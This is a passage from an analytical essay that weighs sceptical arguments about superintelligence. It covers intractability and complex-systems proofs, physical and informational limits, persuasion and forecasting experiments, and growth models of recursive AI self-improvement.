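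The proof does work if her method has to learn from any examples that a computer can generate efficiently. Guerzhoy says the appendix to the original paper requires this, and quotes its phrase "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything an efficient program can do, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, it concerns learners that must handle every kind of problem.

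He shows the gap by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The same mathematics then implies that no program can learn to label the photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

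Guerzhoy also compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles in which a solver has to make many yes-or-no choices that satisfy a long list of conditions. No known method solves every such puzzle quickly, but a computer can solve even enormous ones if each condition involves only two choices. Showing that a particular puzzle is hard therefore requires examining that puzzle. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess. Nobody has shown that ordinary behaviour is as patternless as the output of a hash function.

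Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm, including ones whose outputs no program could learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the written steps can be included in the data, which may make the task much easier to learn. Hiding essential information, such as the secret key to a code, is an easy way to make a task unlearnable, but such tasks are poor evidence about human ability in general.

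Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI can be built. The network that learned ImageNet had a built-in bias well suited to pictures, and he allows that people may never find one good enough for human-level AI. The original paper assumes that Dr. Ingenia has perfect data, which makes her task easier than a real engineer's, but it also requires her to learn from arbitrary examples, which makes it harder. Its result therefore doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for the real task.

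Van Rooij and colleagues also warn that AI will always be wrong in exponentially many situations, but this could be true of a program that behaves like a person in nearly all situations. About 10<sup>30</sup> situations can be described in 100 bits, so a program that behaved like a person in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10<sup>28</sup>.

Even a repaired proof might not rule out superintelligence, because it would be about copying human behaviour from examples. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself and surpassed human players, so a machine can exceed the human level at a task without first learning to act like a human, at least where the rules define success.

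### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument and replies to objections. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists who hold that the mind is a physical process. They claim that nobody can make a good enough mathematical model of that process, and that a computer can only run such models.

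They contrast "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, with complex systems. A complex system, such as a person living in a society, exchanges energy with its surroundings, reacts differently in different contexts and has no fixed range of possible states. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, critiques the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He sets out their reasoning roughly as follows.

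1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

The main mathematical idea in the fourth premise is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, the average roll of a die will be about 3.5 whether one person rolls 6,000 times or 6,000 people roll once each. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ because each case's outcomes depend on its own history.

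Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The table shows what happens to players who each start with $100.

| Results of two rounds | Chance | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 1/4 | $225 |
| One win and one loss | 1/2 | $90 |
| Two losses | 1/4 | $36 |

The average is $110.25, or 5% growth per round, yet three players in four have lost money. The average grows because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. In a long game, though, each player has about as many losses as wins, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The square root of 0.9 is about 0.949, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,150 because a few players win enormous amounts, but the typical player has 52 cents and only about 14% of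 players are ahead.

### From the gamble to machine learning

A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on the training data:

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ *ℓ*(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the program's answer to example *i*, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the right answer, and *ℓ* is the penalty for the difference between them. With enough examples and suitable safeguards, a low average penalty is a good guide to future errors, as long as future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A program trained to forecast restaurant bookings on data from 2015 to 2019 could have been very accurate for those years and still failed completely during the lockdowns of April 2020.

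Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so training data can never match the conditions a general intelligence will meet. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, an article in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, they describe language models as merely computing the most likely output from patterns in their training text. On this view, a larger model captures the old patterns more accurately but is no better prepared for new ones.

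Some optimists reply with the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this doesn't help much. The theorem shows that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that training will find them. It also applies to one fixed function, and Landgrebe and Smith believe that no fixed function underlies intelligent behaviour.

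The gamble, however, shows that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent learning. A player who estimates the odds from past rounds can choose to stake only a quarter of her money each time. Her wealth is then multiplied by 1.125 when she wins and by 0.9 when she loses, so it typically grows by about 0.6% a round. The process is still non-ergodic, but she has learned enough to do well. Landgrebe and Smith caution that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, because those lack recurrent patterns. The argument therefore depends on how irregular the world is, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not settle.

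Landgrebe and Smith also treat the loss of a guarantee as proof of failure. When conditions change, low error in training no longer guarantees low error later, but a program may still do well if enough of what it learned continues to apply. The restaurant forecaster failed in 2020, but a program that had learned how infections spread would have had some basis for a forecast. Weather is also a complex system, and forecasters predict it well a few days ahead, though not a month ahead. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and even count language models among them. They would have to show that no partial model can be good enough for human-level performance.

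Rapaport thinks they set the standard too high. They expect self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have accidents, and a car that had fewer serious ones would be an improvement. He also points out that they rule out only the "known" types of mathematical model. This would show only that human-level AI is impossible with current methods, unless they can also show that no other kind of model could exist.

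People face the same mismatch between past and future, because they also learn from a finite number of experiences in a changing world. Nobody's childhood is a representative sample of their adult life. The first doctors to treat a new disease had no earlier cases to learn from, so they relied on what they knew of other diseases and made mistakes. People have general intelligence anyway, so this mismatch cannot make it impossible.

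### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

Engineers often build things that they cannot model. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the internet and the global economy as examples, and adds that researchers build larger AI models without understanding how they work inside. A reader objected in a comment that the problem is a lack of representative training data, whether or not anyone understands the result. Landgrebe and Smith count a trained network as a "huge implicit" model, so pointing out that nobody wrote its equations by hand is not enough to refute their argument.

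A better reply is that the network does not have to model a brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which reproduces its internal steps, from simulating it, which only requires the same outputs. He says that many AI researchers want only the second, and that AGI only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without predicting how Lee's neurons would fire. Someone who argues that AGI is impossible would have to show that broad competence, unlike competence at Go, requires modeling a brain.

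The difference Landgrebe and Smith propose is that much of human intelligence is practical and works below the level of consciousness, so they believe no suitable training data could ever exist. It is hard, for example, to write down how to carry a sofa round a corner. But a robot can generate its own data by trying, much as a person does, so the lack of written examples does not show that a machine could never learn this.

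Their requirement for a brain model matters most in their reply to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which optimists use to argue that a computer could simulate a brain. They raise three objections to that argument.

| Their point | How far it goes |
|---|---|
| The principle is an unproven conjecture, and physics has only incomplete models of nature | This is a fair limit on anyone who treats the principle as proof, but it gives no reason to think that brains are an exception |
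| A simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, plus the brain's surroundings | This makes an exact physical copy hopeless, but not a coarser emulation or a machine that works differently |
| Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events, and would not predict an open environment | The same is true of a living brain, which also follows one course and cannot predict its environment exactly |

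On the second point, Landgrebe and Smith concede that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable if known, only that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions. Their argument therefore leaves open whether a digital computer could realise a human-level mind. Although they present it as a mathematical impossibility, it is in practice a claim about what people can build.

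The third point holds even if more is conceded. An exact simulation of a person's brain, with a camera and microphone in place of eyes and ears, would respond to new events as that person would. It would be poor at forecasting the economy, as most people are, but it would still have human-level intelligence.

### Why brains would be an exception

Anyone who accepts that people think with physical brains has to explain why these barriers stop every machine but not the brain. Penrose gives the most specific answer, which is that the brain uses a quantum process no computer can reproduce. But he expects such a process because of the argument from Gödel's theorem, so he needs separate evidence for it from physics or neuroscience.

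Van Rooij and colleagues have to explain how children learn the language and customs of the people around them within a few years. If this were intractable for every learning method, no child could do it. They could answer that evolution shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years and, unlike Dr. Ingenia, never had to reproduce a behaviour that already existed. That difference is real, but it moves the difficulty from learning to finding a good starting point, and their theorem does not show that engineers cannot find one.

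Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But inherited instincts and years of upbringing look very much like preparation. Even if the description is right, it does not explain how a physical system could have this ability or why an artificial one could not. The lack of a mathematical model of the brain cannot be the reason, because evolution produced brains without one.

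## How much more a greater intelligence could do

Even if a machine can be more intelligent than any person, a sceptic can reply that the extra intelligence would achieve little, because the world limits what anyone can know or do. Perhaps medicine, politics and business are more like tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, than like Go.

To make this case, the sceptic has to show both that a limit exists and that people are already close to it. Mathematics or physics can often establish the limit, but showing how close people are to it requires evidence about people.

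### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues, who wrote that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, list the limits that would still apply to it.

| Kind of limit | What it means for an ASI |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and computing takes energy |
| Real time | It has to wait for experiments that it cannot simulate precisely enough |
| Manipulating matter | Some arrangements of matter are out of reach with finite space and energy, and building anything takes time |
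| Ignorance | Its measurements have finite precision, so it can neither predict nor control everything |
| Computational complexity | Some problems take too many steps for any computer |
| Logic | No program can answer every mathematical question |

All six apply to people too. The DeepMind team still thinks AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. They add that it is hard to tell from the list whether an ASI could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

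### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *D* days, a forecast that starts with error *e* stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable maximum *E*, after

*T* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*) days.

Suppose a forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.25 degrees, errors in the forecast double every two days, and an error of 8 degrees makes the forecast useless. The error grows from 0.25 to 8 degrees after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. The table shows what longer forecasts would require.

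| Length of forecast | Initial error allowed | Improvement in measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.25 degrees | None |
| 20 days | 0.008 degrees | 32 times |
| 30 days | 0.0002 degrees | 1,024 times |
| One year | About 10<sup>−54</sup> degrees | About 3 × 10<sup>53</sup> times |

Forecasting each extra day ahead requires measurements about 1.4 times as precise, however intelligent the forecaster is. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this implies, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Meteorologists often put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

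So no superintelligence will know whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. But a farmer choosing a crop needs to know the usual rainfall, which can be predictable even when the weather on a single day is not. An agent can also prepare for storms it cannot foresee, for example by building a stronger roof. And chaos has little to do with many valuable problems, such as proving a theorem or finding a flaw in a program.

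### Problems that are hard for any mind

A salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. There are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. With 25 cities it would need almost ten million years. A faster machine barely helps, because each added city multiplies the work.

In practice, people use methods that avoid checking every route. Some have found the provably shortest route through tens of thousands of cities, and quicker ones routinely find routes only a few per cent longer than the shortest. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that complexity limits often concern the worst case, while approximate solutions do well in practice. The improvement over checking every route is also an example of what intelligence can achieve on a hard problem.

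Many of the limits are unproven. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, is the conjecture that for yes-or-no puzzles like those in Guerzhoy's comparison, the time needed to solve the hardest ones grows exponentially with the number of choices, *n*. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of it in 2026. Even a correct refutation might have little practical effect. If the number of steps grew as 2<sup>√*n*</sup> instead of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, a puzzle with 10,000 choices would still take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

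### Experiments and missing data

A machine that thinks a million times faster than a chemist would still have to wait for patients in a drug trial to recover or die. Suppose developing a new drug takes ten years, four of thinking and six of trials. Instant thought would cut the total only to six years.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress this limit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The program AlphaZero taught itself to play games in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not safely expand testing on real roads any faster. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy will probably require experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should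 let AI developers expand those experiments quickly.

Better thinking can still get more out of each experiment. Suppose one drug in ten passes its trials. If a machine could choose candidates well enough that one in two passed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. The possible gain depends on how often human researchers test the wrong thing, and in drug development most candidates fail.

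Collecting more data of the same kind cannot close every gap in knowledge. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), gives the example of people who do not answer surveys. The household response rate for a major US government survey was 67.1% in July 2025. If 60% of those who respond have some characteristic, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from 40% (if none of the others have it) to 73% (if all of them do). Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%, at which the same 60% result would leave a range of about 1% to 99%.

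A researcher can narrow the range only by adding assumptions, which may be wrong, or a different type of data, such as official income records. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that today's dominant kind of AI will do this better than people. They are right that no amount of intelligence can extract an answer that the data do not contain. But thinking of a new source of data is an intellectual task, and a better researcher would presumably be better at it.

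### Physical limits on computing

Bremermann's limit, one of the physical bounds that Genewein and colleagues list, caps the speed of computation at about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second per kilogram of matter. Bostrom's highest estimate for the brain was 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The units differ, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Nobody knows how to build anything close to the limit, and limits on energy and heat will stop engineers long before they reach it.

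The speed of light limits how large a single mind can be. Even at that speed, a signal takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, much longer than a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. A planet-sized computer would therefore have to do most of its thinking in separate regions. But this constraint gives no reason to expect a ceiling on intelligence near the human level.

### Capability and power

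Without relying on physics, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" obscures the question that matters, which is about power, or "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one more tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

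They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but dispute that capability has to turn into power. A program might be able to run an electricity grid better than any engineer and still have no access to the controls. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a restatement from September 2025, says that readers won over by disappointment with the model GPT-5 may have misunderstood the thesis. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics and is broadly sympathetic to them, but concludes that their best arguments challenge the speed and scale of what enthusiasts expect, not its direction.

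Comparing AI with people using AI tells us little about whether superintelligence is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a person teamed with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. Such a team plays superbly only because the program does. Who controls a very capable machine matters, but that is a separate question from whether the machine can outperform people who don't have it.

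They also expect AI to "blow past human performance" at relatively few real-world tasks, mainly ones where human slowness matters. In many other areas, they think outcomes depend so much on chance that any forecaster or persuader would still face a large "irreducible error", and that people are already near this limit. For example, no amount of intelligence would let someone call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average.

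They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, above all when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that the same will be true of "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They say they have not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

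### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

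| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
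| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The top debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could win a £1,000 prize. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which may have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

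The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

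In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

Much of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

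These results do not refute the prediction as worded, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and £1 is a trivial sum. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, noting that people often give to charity voluntarily. The human persuaders also lacked the teams and tools described in the prediction. They worked alone, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed them down.

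The study does count against the broader idea that skilled people already persuade about as well as anything could. In text conversations with strangers, the AI shifted opinion about 50% more than elite debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the AI won because it was faster, and they accept that people are limited in speed. But they claimed that speed matters in only a few areas, and written persuasion turned out to be one of them.

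### Forecasting

Forecasters usually score a prediction by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average over many questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The forecasting website Metaculus holds a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a summer 2026 blog post, humans took the first two places in the latest completed Cup and an AI came third. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup then under way. An AI has since won a seasonal Cup.

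One win over fifty questions is weak evidence of skill. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% each time while a worse one says 60%. The better forecaster gets the better Brier score only if at least 33 of the 50 events happen, so the worse one wins about one time in five. Luck matters even more when many people and bots compete. The AI that came third in one Cup was in 40th place partway through the next.

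Astral Codex Ten judged the best human forecasters and the best bots too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. That matches the prediction so far, but the post also reports that AI models were improving steadily, at a rate that would take them well past the best people within a year. It calls the prediction a good test case, because if AI levelled off at the human level, that would suggest people are near a limit.

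The mention of teams sets a higher bar than most tests do. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that one widely cited claim of AI "parity" rests on a July 2024 snapshot of elite forecasters who worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but it cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have sometimes tested an easier claim. *AI and Its Consequences* puts 60% on AI meaningfully outperforming most trained humans by the end of November 2026, but its wording covers people working without AI assistance and does not require teams. That forecast could come true without refuting the original prediction.

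People disagree about how much better any forecaster could be. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of sports and film revenues, found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6%. Perhaps the remaining errors were due to chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests even, which makes them harder to predict. The sports markets improved on constant guesses of 50% by about 0.04 points on the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, beat a similar baseline by 0.13.

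The post then estimates the ceiling from past advances, such as the improvement of markets over simple models or of chess engines over human players. If an event that does happen was given a 50% chance in a market of skilled human forecasters, the best possible AI would, by the post's estimate, have given it between 54% and 62% on average. The author admits that the calculations are rough and were done partly with AI, and gives about 70% odds that AI will go far beyond top humans.

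Even on those figures, no mind could be certain about much of the future, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. But a consistent gain of four points would be worth a lot of money to someone who bets on thousands of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also did not say how large a lead would count as "meaningfully" better.

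## Whether machines could improve machines past the human level

Even if nothing in physics or mathematics limits machines to the human level, someone or something still has to design machines that surpass it. The best-known argument that this will happen is that AI systems will design them. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same.

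### Good's argument, step by step

jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, quotes the paragraph in which I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion. Its reasoning has four steps.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it can design a better machine than people can. People designed the first one, so it can improve on itself.
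3. The improved machine is a better designer still, and it designs a better successor in turn.
4. As this repeats, the machines leave human intelligence "far behind".

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first two steps follow from his definition if a better design exists. The third is an extrapolation, and Chalmers needs much the same step to get from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on the one before, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the original. Each step might also take longer than the last.

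The argument also assumes a machine that already surpasses every human, so it doesn't show that anyone will build one. Modern versions start earlier, with AI that is good at AI research and perhaps little else. Such a system could be bad at persuasion or medicine and still speed up work toward superintelligence.

### A model of the feedback

Whether the steps grow or shrink depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort, while the remaining discoveries become harder to make. Economists use a simple equation to weigh them:

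*g* = *c* × *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> / *A*<sup>*β*</sup>

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | The efficiency of AI, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing |
| *g* | The growth rate of *A* |
| *R* | The research effort |
| *λ* | How much extra effort helps; it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work |
| *β* | How quickly research gets harder as *A* rises |
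| *c* | A constant that sets the overall pace |

If a fixed number of people do the research, *R* stays the same and growth slows as *A* rises. With *β* = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>, and each doubling takes 2<sup>*β*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the last. Throughout the table, *β* is 1 and the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

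| *λ* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Twenty doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 years | 273 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the point where it becomes infinite is the original "singularity". No real system reaches that point, and Genewein and colleagues write that growth in finite natural systems usually slows long before it, tracing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows where the slowing would start in AI research, which machines have only begun to automate.

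A *λ* of 1.2 is unusual, because it means twice as many researchers get more than twice as much done. But an explosion doesn't require a *λ* that high, since only the difference between *λ* and *β* matters. With *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling still takes 0.87 times as long as the last.

### Thresholds and delays

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a more detailed model around a "recursive reproduction number", which works like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

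*R*<sub>AI</sub> = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training, and *σ* is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 3%, half of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 2% harder. The number is then 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. If 80% of the gain reaches the next system instead, the number is 1.2.

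A small head start grows over successive generations of AI if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the simple growth model, the number equals *λ*/*β*, so an explosion begins when *λ* exceeds *β*. Burtsev says that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). Neither threshold corresponds to a particular level of intelligence, so AI could begin to amplify its own progress well before it matched a human researcher, or could pass the human level without ever amplifying its own progress.

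Unlike the simple model, this one includes a delay, because an improvement helps research only once developers have built it into a working successor. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a head start can grow by at most 20% per generation. If a generation takes six months, the head start would take about two years to double, however many AI researchers are at work. Good's machines would therefore take time to get far ahead of people, even with a reproduction number above the threshold.

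Labs also learn from each other. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7, too low for either to take off alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or staff who change jobs, their combined number is 1.1, which is high enough for them to take off together.

### Passing the human level slowly

In the bottom row of the growth table, each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion. Efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 30 years and keeps rising after that. If a thousandfold gain were enough for superintelligence, the lack of an explosion would delay it by a couple of decades.

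Burtsev makes the same point with a model that has a built-in limit. In one illustrative scenario, he puts today's AI at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the most that current methods can achieve at 1. Research gets much harder near the limit. With steady effort and no feedback from AI, his equation implies that reaching 0.8 takes four times as long as reaching 0.5, so if AGI took ten years, superintelligence would take forty.

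The scenario assumes that superintelligence lies below the limit. A sceptic could put the limit at 1.2, and then neither fast nor slow progress would reach superintelligence with those methods. The simple growth model includes no limit, so it can't show that none exists. Greater efficiency might also only make copies of a mediocre researcher less expensive to run. But a sceptic who argues this way needs evidence for a limit, and evidence that growth will be gradual does not show that one exists.

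### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that defenders of this intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run short. Even exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

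The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites the standard evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that, since the early 1970s, the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips has grown more than 18-fold.

The growth model suggests that an explosion is still possible despite this. Chip density doubled about twenty times over roughly the period studied, a gain of about a million-fold. The pace stayed fairly steady, so *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> must have risen about as fast as *A*<sup>*β*</sup>. Research effort rose 18-fold, and 18 is about a million to the power 0.21, so *β* was only about a fifth of *λ*. If each doubling of chip density had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated.

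That calculation is crude. It attributes all the progress to researchers and ignores the rising cost of chip factories, and AI research may be harder to sustain than chip design. But it shows why "ideas get harder to find" isn't enough to rule out an explosion. The phrase means that *β* is above zero, but the sceptic's argument requires *β* to be at least as large as *λ*.

Other critics have looked at AI directly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

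Bottlenecks are a separate problem, because the growth model assumes AI does all the research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, considers what happens if AI speeds up only the coding. If other work takes half of everyone's time and nothing can substitute for it, even instant coding can at most double output. The Korea Times gives the Manhattan Project as a historical example. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

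A bottleneck lasts only while the slow part resists improvement, so the limit in Kwa's example rises if AI also learns to choose experiments and interpret results. The limit will remain if the slow part is an experiment that occupies a building full of chips for a month. Neither kind of bottleneck sets a maximum level of intelligence, though, and a project can build physical capacity it lacks, as the Manhattan Project did with the enormous factories it needed.

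Thorstad's point about linear gains has a similar consequence. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to performance, then exponential growth in computing produces steady progress, which eventually passes any fixed level. Sceptics need to show that the growth in computing will stop before performance reaches that level.

### Chollet on minds and civilisations

François Chollet gave a different reason for doubt in a 2017 essay, "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that a brain needs a body, an upbringing and a culture to become intelligent, and that most of what people can do depends on the books, tools and institutions around them. No individual has ever designed a mind better than their own, but civilisation as a whole gradually improves human abilities.

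He also argued that the world already contains self-improving systems. In science, for example, researchers use their discoveries to build better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. By his account, scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the effort put into it has grown exponentially.

Chollet's first argument works best against a single machine that improves itself in isolation. Developers train current AI on a large share of what people have written, and they can run thousands of copies that divide up the work. Such a system starts with the culture that Chollet says a mind requires, but it still needs laboratories, chips and contact with the world.

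The comparison with science leaves out that instruments improved over the centuries while the brains using them hardly changed, and that a discovery didn't by itself produce more scientists. In the growth model, *R* did not rise in step with *A*. With an AI that improves the researchers themselves, it would. The history of human science shows that a process can build on its own results for centuries without explosive growth, but it can't show how fast progress would be with such an AI.

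Chollet doubts there will be an intelligence explosion, but he is not sceptical of AI in general. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, which aims to build AGI by combining neural networks with a search for short programs. A safety researcher commenting on an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport counts Chollet among the experts who doubt large language models but consider superintelligence plausible, or even likely, within 20 years.

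### Newport's charge of sleight of hand

In his late 2025 essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport criticizes how people use the self-improvement argument. He says that when he presses believers on how anyone would build a superintelligence, nearly all reply that a slightly superhuman AI would build a better one, and so on. He calls this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that spares them from explaining anything. He compares them to someone who lectures a bioethics conference on how to fence in a cloned tyrannosaur when nobody knows how to clone one.

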